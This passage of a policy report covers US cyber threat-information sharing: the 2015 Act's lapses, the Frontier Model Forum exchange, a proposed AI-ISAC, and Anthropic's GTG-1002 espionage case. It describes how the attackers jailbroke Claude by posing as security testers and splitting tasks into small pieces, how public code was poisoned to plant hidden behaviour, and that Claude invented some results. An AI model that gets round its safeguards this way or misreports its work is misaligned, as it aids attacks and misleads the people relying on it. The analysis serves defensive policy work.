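### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress wrote the 2015 Act with a ten-year limit and has since extended it only for months at a time:

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
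| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The third extension passed with broad support as part of a bill to fund the whole government. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reports that the Senate approved the bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, and ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports that the House followed by 370 to 48. Including the extension in a funding bill tied the Act to disputes that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

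Information that companies shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but the status of information shared during a lapse is less clear. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* explains that the February law changed only the Act's end date. Since the Act applies to a single period that began in 2015, moving the end date appears to close the gap, and Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 therefore probably has protection now, although its lawyers couldn't have promised that when it was deciding whether to share.

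### How much sharing fell

Nobody appears to have published a count of how much less companies shared during the lapses. A congressional staff member quoted by CNAS expected expiry to cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90%, but people who watched the first lapse saw no drop that large. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the effect on sharing seems to have been limited. Daniel, who wants Congress to renew the Act and so had no reason to play down the damage, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension.

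Daniel did think the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This loss is hard to measure. If 40 companies send an exchange 1,000 indicators a month and five others decide not to join, the exchange will still count 1,000. AI start-ups could easily be among those five, because many have no long-standing arrangements to rely on.

Automated Indicator Sharing, the CISA system that sends indicators directly to participants' computers, wouldn't clearly show the loss either. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA would keep the system running if the Act expired. But most of its indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so traffic could remain high even if companies stopped contributing. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA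 in the year after the Act first expired, which he blamed on staff and funding cuts.

A six-week lapse is also a poor test of permanent expiry, because many companies expected Congress to renew the Act and some had contracts that allowed them to continue sharing. A former senior CISA official told MeriTalk that the lapse would cause no immediate disruption, but that companies with new indicators would have to talk to their lawyers before sharing them. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* similarly advised that sharing was as valuable as before but carried different risks. Even if companies eventually shared every indicator, a week of legal review would have made an indicator useless against the Langflow attackers, who needed less than a day.

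The evidence suggests that the Act increased information sharing, but it is general. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had helped sharing between federal agencies and others. Wiley Rein credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telephone networks. The FBI praised companies' cooperation in that case, but they might have cooperated without the Act.

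### Section 1706

The House has passed a ten-year renewal of the Act as part of its annual defence bill. The bill passed by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. According to MeriTalk, section 1706 of the bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure. It would also update the government's procedures and guidance, and address AI that companies use strictly for cybersecurity. Agencies would have to maintain their ability to share indicators in real time and to offer voluntary technical help to the organisations that use them.

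Defining AI in the Act wouldn't by itself settle whether the Act covers jailbreaks. A language model is already software, so the doubt is whether getting it to produce forbidden text harms the security of a system. Congress would have to change the definition of a threat or a security control, or list information about jailbreaks and distillation among what companies may share. Updated guidance could help with easier cases, such as by confirming that the text of a prompt injection is a cyber threat indicator.

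Thirty-five business associations representing banks, utilities and other industries asked the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees on 1 November to keep section 1706 in the final bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They argued that AI leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that quick sharing depends on legal certainty. Industry groups said in an earlier letter, reported by Federal News Network, that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, also depends on the Act.

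These groups represent companies that would receive the legal protection, so their support is unsurprising, but they make a good point about certainty. A company that builds a system for sharing indicators automatically needs to know that it can use the system for years, and it can't be sure of that when the law may expire in December. The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for cybersecurity services could collapse without the Act, which also authorises companies to monitor networks. That seems too strong, since the market survived six weeks without the Act.

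Supporters disagree about how long the renewal should be. Daniel favours a medium-term extension of the current text, which would give Congress time to add new kinds of AI information. The CNAS article, which he helped write, calls an unchanged extension a missed opportunity but warns against letting the Act lapse while Congress improves it. A ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty but would remove the deadline that forces Congress to revisit the definitions. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could take the more drastic step of requiring some organisations, such as cloud providers or hospitals, to share threat information.

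### Free speech and privacy

Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Act. He wants an amendment that would bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how these companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if the Senate adopted the amendment, which he said he had offered for more than two years. CNAS reports that he has also sought to remove the Act's liability protections.

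Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, since people in Washington often call both CISA. Peters has introduced two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. The second would also rename it the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act and explicitly protect what companies shared during the first lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a similar bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, but the full House hadn't voted on it by October.

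Paul is concerned about a real use of government influence, but the Act does little to enable it. A social media post about an election is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, and the Act's definition of a threat excludes speech protected by the First Amendment. Congress could pass his amendment as a separate law, but Paul has more bargaining power if he attaches it to a renewal that almost everyone else wants.

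Privacy groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the original bill in 2015, when privacy and the government's use of the information were among the main points of debate in Congress. The Act requires companies to remove personal information only if they recognise it and it is unrelated to a threat. The threat indicators they share then go automatically to several federal agencies, and prosecutors can use them for some crimes besides hacking. A person whose details are in an indicator can't obtain it through a public-records request and generally can't sue the company for sharing it.

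According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general haven't found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. CNAS similarly argues that ten years of experience have largely answered the privacy objections. These findings are reassuring about compliance, but critics objected that the Act itself permits too much. If a company shared a person's details because they were directly related to a threat, the inspectors wouldn't count that as a violation.

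AI makes this complaint more serious because a conversation with an assistant can include medical problems, family disputes and political opinions, while server addresses and file fingerprints usually reveal little about a person. If Congress adds AI to the Act, it could require companies to share only the part of a conversation that contains the attack. The government would then hold less private material, but analysts sometimes need the earlier messages to understand how an attack worked.

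### The December deadline

Section 1706 depends on a defence bill that Congress may not pass. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version in July, citing the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some senior lawmakers fear the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades.

On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a vote on a large package to keep the government open after 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the package may also include the defence bill and that Thune hoped to release the text over the weekend. If section 1706 is in the package and Congress passes it, companies will have protection until 2035. Congress could instead give the Act a fourth short extension in a funding bill. If it does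 neither, the Act will lapse for a third time.

A long-term renewal should become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses his chairmanship. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* identifies Maggie Hassan as the committee's incoming chair. She co-sponsored Peters's first bill, which would extend the Act for ten years without changing its definitions.

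## The Frontier Model Forum agreement and the proposed AI information-sharing center

Even with the 2015 Act's protection, AI developers need a channel for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Six large developers have exchanged information privately since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. The US government has been planning a broader body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), since July 2025 but apparently hasn't opened it.

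### The Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that all the members signed a voluntary agreement after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. It covers three kinds of information:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
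|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a leading AI model | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Likely attackers, their methods, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

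The first category includes jailbreaks, which rarely get a CVE number and which the 2015 Act may not cover. If a researcher tells one company about a jailbreak that works on three companies' models, that company can choose to tell the other two, provided all three belong to the Forum.

"Threats" has a narrower meaning here than usual. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write ransomware and attacks a hospital with it, the case might not count as a threat, because the target is the hospital and not the chatbot. It could still qualify under another heading, for example if the criminal used a jailbreak.

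The third category is the most commercially sensitive, because competitors can learn how good an unreleased model is from a warning about what it can do. The agreement therefore limits what recipients may do with the information. An issue brief that the Forum published two days before the NIST workshop in May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If one member reports that a training method made its model much better at finding software flaws, another may build a test for that ability but may not use the method to improve its own coding product. This limit is probably hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they have read and one of the permitted uses is creating training data to close known safety gaps.

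Only members receive the information for now. The Forum says it keeps the exchange confidential, protects members' intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It hasn't explained publicly whether a member may warn a business customer about something learned from another member, or whether members label information as ISACs do.

No government agency appears to receive information through the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An agency might therefore hear about a jailbreak from one developer without learning that five others had already tested it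 on their models.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum first tried sharing material that members had already published. It briefed researchers at the other companies on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its models. Such briefings add no new facts, but they can get published information to the right engineer sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use prompts", questions that could come from either a legitimate scientist or someone making a weapon. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements",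 but it did not describe any.

The best-documented use concerns distillation, which here means copying a rival's model by asking it large numbers of questions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to a longer version of the story in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

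Sharing information can help developers detect coordinated accounts. Suppose someone opens 1,000 accounts with each of three developers and uses each account to ask 1,000 questions. Each account's activity would look normal for a busy customer, but together the accounts would collect three million answers. If one developer notices that 200 of its accounts share a payment card, it can alert the other two, and they can search for the same card.

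The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars in profit each year, a person familiar with the findings told Bloomberg. Protecting profits isn't one of the Forum's nine permitted uses. Meserole instead argued to Congress on security grounds that a copied model gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if the copier releases it openly. That argument is fair, but the exchange still raises a competition problem because it lets three rivals act together against companies that undercut their prices. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation, so the members are probably still unsure what they can legally share.

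The copying also affects developers outside the Forum. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Grok's developer, xAI, isn't a Forum member, so it had no right to whatever the other three developers had learned in the spring, but the agencies' warning was public and available to everyone.

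Outsiders know very little else about the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates in 14 months, and none gives the number of reports, how long they took to arrive, or what any recipient changed. With only six members, each company can probably tell if another takes information without sharing any, but the public can't. All the praise for the exchange comes from the Forum. The Forum has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many jailbreaks members shared and how many the recipients then blocked without helping anyone attack a model.

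### What developers promise in writing

Developers also make promises about sharing in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will prevent catastrophic harm from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these on 65 criteria, one of which was sharing information with other companies and governments. They give these five results:

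| Developer | What the framework promises | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify the US government if a model needs more than its "ASL-2" safeguards, and to share dangerous weapons-related abilities with bodies such as the Forum | 90% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | To share threat intelligence with industry partners, and more detail with its government | 90% |
| Amazon | Threat sharing with other developers and agencies, including patterns and indicators through the Forum | 75% |
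| Google DeepMind | Lists the kinds of information, but only vaguely names recipients such as "appropriate government authorities" | 50% |
| OpenAI | To work with government and industry bodies, without specifying what it would share | 10% |

Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 25% or less. Many of the weaker ones use words such as "may" or "aim to", or mention outsiders only as advisers to the company.

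The scores measure how firm and specific a company's wording is, which can be very different from what the company does. OpenAI scored 10% but is the only company to have publicly confirmed its part in the exchange on distillation. Firm promises still matter because outsiders can check whether a company kept them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine could easily lead a cautious lawyer to prefer "may share" to "will share".

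xAI's wording became weaker during 2025. In February its framework promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and by August it said only "we may notify". Other frameworks have changed too. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so the promises in the table may no longer be current.

### The government's planned center

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. AI companies could use it to compare threats and brief the government,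 which could then warn a power company or hospital about a flaw in a model it uses, for example.

On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and now its acting director, said that a draft memo on how to set up the center was going through the agencies, that it contained "a couple of different options", and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were still working out how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. Andersen hoped to get the design right the first time, so that companies wouldn't later feel they had to set up a parallel group.

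There appears to have been no public decision since then. In May the Office of the National Cyber Director sent large technology companies questions about AI, security and information sharing, and some hesitated to reveal sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the president's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information, as well as ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. These plans overlap with the center's purpose, but CNA reports no decision to open it. CISA would also have to help run the center with a reduced staff.

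A private group has been using the same name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) advertised a launch webinar on 23 October 2025 whose speakers included former Homeland Security officials. The group offers to monitor threats at sea and in space as well as attacks involving AI. A company that searches for "AI-ISAC" could easily mistake the group for the government's center.

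### Whether AI needs its own center

The information technology industry's long-standing ISAC, IT-ISAC, opposes creating a new one for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats to its members and tell them which matter most. IT-ISAC says that it already has forums for AI threats, that other centers also monitor these threats, and that the government could share its intelligence with all of these centers today.

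IT-ISAC isn't neutral, because it might lose members or influence to a new center. Like Lucas's view that existing fields can cover AI, its argument applies better to attacks made with AI than to attacks on the models. A hospital's security team can't do much with the wording of a jailbreak. The few developers who can use it are competitors, so they need rules about what the others may do with it.

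Meserole also told Congress to build on existing channels, because trusted relationships are faster to use than new institutions. The Forum is one of those channels, so he too has an interest in that choice. Later, in September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the MS-ISAC, the existing information-sharing center for state and local governments. But the pilot is about using AI to defend these governments' networks, and it doesn't obviously help anyone share information about attacks on AI.

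Supporters of a new center reply that no existing body brings together AI developers, data center operators, and the intelligence agencies that know who is attacking them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose inviting five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four cloud operators (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) and four parts of the government, including the National Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies would identify the foreign groups behind attacks and warn of operations in progress, while the companies would supply incident reports and details of new attack methods.

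Poisoned training data is a good example of a threat developers could warn each other about. Developers collect much of the same public text and code, so one attacker can reach several of them at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safeguards. They also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. A developer that finds such documents could warn its rivals not to train on them, but Banerjee and Aarne doubt that existing antitrust protections cover such a warning. They want the Department of Homeland Security to promise explicitly that the protections apply.

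The gap is a little smaller than supporters suggest. Forum members Amazon, Microsoft and Google run three of the four clouds on the list, and only two of the nine company names, Oracle and xAI, are those of non-members. But the Forum's agreement deals with dangers specific to advanced AI, so it may not cover an ordinary break-in at a data center, and the agencies do not take part in it.

Banerjee and Aarne also think the Action Plan's center would have the wrong members. As they read it, the plan would serve the hospitals and power companies that use AI but leave out the developers. Andersen's remarks in February suggest that officials now want to include the AI industry. If so, the center would have to serve both developers, who want the exact text of an attack, and users such as hospitals, which want to know whether to switch off their AI assistants.

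Another design is an AI threat fusion center, which Hersman (2026) argues for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Gekker and colleagues prefer a dedicated body such as an ISAC, but suggest that it could do some fusion work, with analysts from several organisations combining what they know during an attack. They also recommend extending the technical standards that security teams already use, which would make it easier to connect a new center to existing ones.

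### How information sharing came second

Information sharing ranks second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities in the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Supporters of the proposed center can cite these rankings, but the agenda's details support it less than the rankings do.

The researchers started with about 60 possible projects, based partly on interviews with five experts. Fourteen people then met at a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Before averaging, the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. They calculated cost-effectiveness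 like this:

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Information sharing" was originally three separate projects, which the researchers merged after the scoring:

| Original project | Importance | Place by importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sharing threat intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 | 2nd | 0.14 |
| Better structures for sharing, such as an ISAC for AI | 37.89 | 7th | 0.08 |
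| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | Outside the top ten | 0.59 |

Having the government tell developers what it knows therefore ranked second, and IT-ISAC says this would not require a new center. An ISAC for AI ranked seventh and was about one-seventh as cost-effective as the protocols. Participants considered it more important than the protocols, so it must need more effort, face more existing competition, or both.

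The exact rankings don't mean much either. If all 14 people rated a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points. Participants could also skip projects, which gives each remaining vote more weight. So one or two people could have closed the 8.9-point gap between second and seventh place. The ranking is decent evidence that well-informed people care about the problem, but it doesn't show which institution should solve it.

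### Who would miss out

Half of the 12 developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored are outside the Forum: xAI, NVIDIA, G42, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. A 20-person start-up that trains its own model to read medical scans would probably wait a long time. It isn't on Banerjee and Aarne's list for the government center either. Inviting small developers to join might not be enough, since many small banks stayed out of FS-ISAC. A small developer may need a short message listing the changes to make, because it has nobody to read a stream of technical reports.

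Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different kind of warning. Meta, which offers such models, can learn of a new jailbreak through its membership in the Forum, but it can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded, and it doesn't know who all of those people are. A private exchange can't reach them, and a public notice would also alert attackers. The government has included developers of open-source models in a separate coordination group for AI-found vulnerabilities, announced in July 2026, though officials didn't name the developers, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

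Businesses that use AI get nothing directly from the Forum, though they benefit when a member blocks an attack on its own servers. The government center should warn the bank with the poisoned fraud model, because banks belong to a critical infrastructure sector. The wholesaler whose assistant reads invoices probably doesn't belong to one, so the center might not warn it, even if both businesses use the same model. Developers have their customers' contact details, so the center could reach many such businesses if its rules let developers pass warnings on.

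Foreign developers are harder to include. The Forum's six members are all American companies, and a center led by Homeland Security would presumably serve American interests first. Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver could be useful members, since the same jailbreak can work on models from different countries. DeepSeek is a much harder case because OpenAI accuses it of copying, and the Forum's members would be unlikely to show it how they detect copying. But people in many countries run DeepSeek's models, and its engineers would need to know about poisoned data as much as anyone. The members could agree to send such companies a narrow set of safety warnings without describing their detection methods.

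Consumers couldn't do much with a list of indicators. They need developers to fix flaws and businesses to tell them when their data has leaked, but neither body would require this. They may also need protection from the information sharing itself. If developers share details of suspicious accounts, a researcher whom one company wrongly flags as an attacker could lose access to several assistants at once, with no way to find out which company flagged them. An independent appeal process would help, as would requiring each developer to review its own evidence before closing an account.

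## Anthropic's 2025 espionage report: AI developers as a source of threat information

An attacker who works through an AI model leaves a record with the model's developer. The victim of a break-in ordinarily sees only the traffic that reaches its own network, but the developer may have the attacker's instructions, the list of other targets, the output of each hacking tool and the model's notes on the stolen data. The developer can also warn companies that the attacker failed to breach and that never noticed the attempt.

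The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

### A campaign run through Claude

The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002, without setting out its evidence for the attribution. It gives these dates:

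| Date in 2025 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Detected the activity and began to investigate |
| The next ten days | Banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate", worked with authorities |
| 13 November | Published its account |

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The report doesn't give the date the campaign began or the dates Anthropic notified each victim, so outsiders can't tell how long a victim went without a warning. The public learned of the campaign about seven weeks after the ten-day investigation.

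The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing a client's defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked like routine testing on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while a person approved the major steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. At its busiest, the operation made several requests per second, too fast for a person to type.

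Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it counted. The person's share in the example would be between 1% and 14% if measured by time, but much larger if measured by importance, since people picked the targets and decided what to steal.

Claude also made up some of its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check what it told them. A developer reading the logs has to do the same, because the model may say it copied a customer database when it didn't. Passing on such a claim unchecked could start a false alarm.

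### The missing indicators

Anthropic's 13-page report contains no server addresses, file fingerprints or other indicators. Security researchers complained that without them they could not search their own networks for the attackers or check the company's account. A hospital's security team, for example, could learn from the report that such attacks happen, but not whether the group had attacked the hospital. Anthropic, which sells AI, also used the report to recommend that security teams try AI for defence.

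There are some reasonable replies to this criticism. Anthropic privately notified affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, who most needed the details. The attackers relied mostly on open-source testing tools, whose traces would match those of many legitimate testers. Indicators also go out of date sooner than descriptions of methods, and Cisco Talos, a threat research group, calls them "only the tactical layer" of threat intelligence.

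These replies don't fully answer the complaint. The attackers must have connected from some addresses, and an organisation that Anthropic didn't know about could have searched its logs for them. Anthropic's later practice also suggests that it could have published more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several cases, such as the addresses attackers connected from, their Telegram groups and the places where they put stolen data.

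The longer report also drew complaints. The National (2026) quotes an X user who objected that Anthropic keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". This is only one person's post, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. They could check the addresses against their own records, which is another reason to publish them.

### What to search for when the attack is a conversation

A model developer could share several kinds of trace, and each suits a different recipient:

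| Trace | Who could search for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address of an attacker's server | Anyone with network logs | The attacker can change it quickly |
| Email or payment card behind an account | Other AI developers | The account may be stolen |
| The false story told to the model | Other AI developers | Easy to reword, and honest testers say similar things |
| Order and speed of the requests | Other AI developers and, in part, the target | Looks like authorised testing |

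The last two come closest to describing what GTG-1002 did, but they produce false alarms. Suppose 10,000 accounts use a model to test networks, and 20 of them belong to attackers. A rival gives the model's developer a pattern that matches 90% of attackers and 2% of honest testers. The developer uses it to flag 18 attackers and about 200 honest testers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. A bank can block a malicious file automatically, but a developer would need a person to review each flagged account before closing it.

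Anthropic staff have tried to describe attackers' use of Claude with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against ordinary computer systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched 13,873 actions by 832 accounts, all banned by the company over a year, to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, which scored 100, used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more.

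Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its software chained the techniques together and let Claude decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a security team can't record it in its usual format. Anthropic is talking to MITRE about adding one. The conclusion follows partly from how the score is built, since one of its three parts is how much the model contributed to the harm. Still, a list of techniques does seem to leave out what was new about the campaign.

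The strongest single sign of a high-risk account was a request for help moving from one hacked machine to another. Accounts that made this request had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Only 54 of the 832 accounts made it, so a search for this sign alone would miss most of the accounts in the study. The study also included no legitimate security testers, who make the same kind of request, so it can't show how many false alarms the search would raise.

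### Indicators for attacks on models

Attacks on AI systems often leave a file to examine, which makes them easier to describe. The March 2026 paper by Krawczyk and colleagues proposes a shared database of such evidence. A security team would first look for exact matches to known file fingerprints, public repositories or server addresses, then for close matches to catch altered copies.

Deep hashing is one way to find close matches. Software extracts features of a model, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the arrangement of its layers, and reduces them to a string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get similar strings. If a known malicious model has the string 10110010 and a newly downloaded one has 10110110, they differ in only one place out of eight, so the team should look more closely. Real strings are longer, but the comparison works the same way and is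 very fast.

The method might help other banks find altered copies of the poisoned fraud model. But a poisoned model can be almost identical to the clean model it came from, so a close match could also be the harmless original, and someone would still have to find out how the difference affects the model's behavior.

Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed existing methods but didn't build or test the database. They don't settle which signs show that someone has tampered with a model, but they suggest starting with unusual outputs, poisoned data and suspicious updates. They found few documented malicious models, and the largest collection of hostile prompts they list has 602,000 samples but no labels.

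This information also ages quickly. One of the example server addresses was last seen in an attack in December 2019. Blocking another could cut off innocent users because it belongs to Sri Lanka's education and research network.

The paper offers much less for a campaign like GTG-1002's, in which nobody tampered with the model. It mentions searching for patterns of behaviour over time but doesn't say which patterns.

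### What a developer can pass on

Customer privacy is harder to protect when an attacker uses a customer's account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The attacker's program switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. A developer that gave police the name on such an account would be identifying a victim, and the account's log would mix the owner's private work with the attack.

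The logs can also contain stolen data. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, and links to Russian espionage, took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It used AI to extract and organise stolen material. A developer that shared whole conversations from such a case could spread the records further. The 2015 Act may protect a company that shares the part describing the attack, but the company must first separate that part from the rest.

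The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store other people's communications from giving the contents to the government without legal process, with exceptions such as emergencies. It is unsettled how far the Act covers conversations with an AI model. Police and intelligence agencies may want an account left open so they can identify its user, while the victims want it closed at once. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, which protected victims sooner but alerted the attackers that they had been detected.

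Publishing details of an attack also risks teaching other attackers. The September 2026 report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Other developers can use the prompts to train filters, but attackers can try them on other models. By then, Anthropic was seeing every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, use GTG-1002's methods. Its 2025 report is unlikely to be the main reason these methods spread, because anyone can download free programs that work in much the same way.

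Publishing an indicator also alerts the attacker, who can then change it. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software and rebuild the software until they didn't. A published fingerprint of that software would not stay useful for long. Sharing the fingerprint privately would help only slightly more, because the agents would rebuild the software as soon as a security product began blocking it.

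### Reports by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

Microsoft also saw GTG-20006's activity. The group hacked at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that tried to infect their devices. Microsoft published an account of this method, which it called CaptiveCrunch, in July 2026. Anthropic's report two months later added information from the attacker's side, including more than 20 organisations that appeared in the group's plans and operations.

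Microsoft often sees an attack through its customers' devices and accounts, so it can report on attackers regardless of which model they use. It attributed an October 2026 attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The group tried to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, and the security company Huntress found that it had succeeded with at least 162. A model developer's logs might have shown the attempts, but Microsoft and Huntress were better placed to see which ones succeeded.

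Google can observe activity on both its Gemini models and its email, phone and cloud services. In November 2025, its threat researchers described malicious programs that query a language model while they run. Others can search for the file such a program leaves, whereas GTG-1002's conversations with Claude left no such file.

OpenAI is in a similar position to Anthropic and mainly reports on accounts it has banned. Its first such report, in February 2024, covered five state-linked groups and came from work with Microsoft, which published its own report the same day.

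The companies don't use a common format or common names for threat groups. Anthropic says its findings on GTG-20006 are consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group. A small company's security team could easily read reports on both without realising that they may describe the same people.

### Warnings from governments

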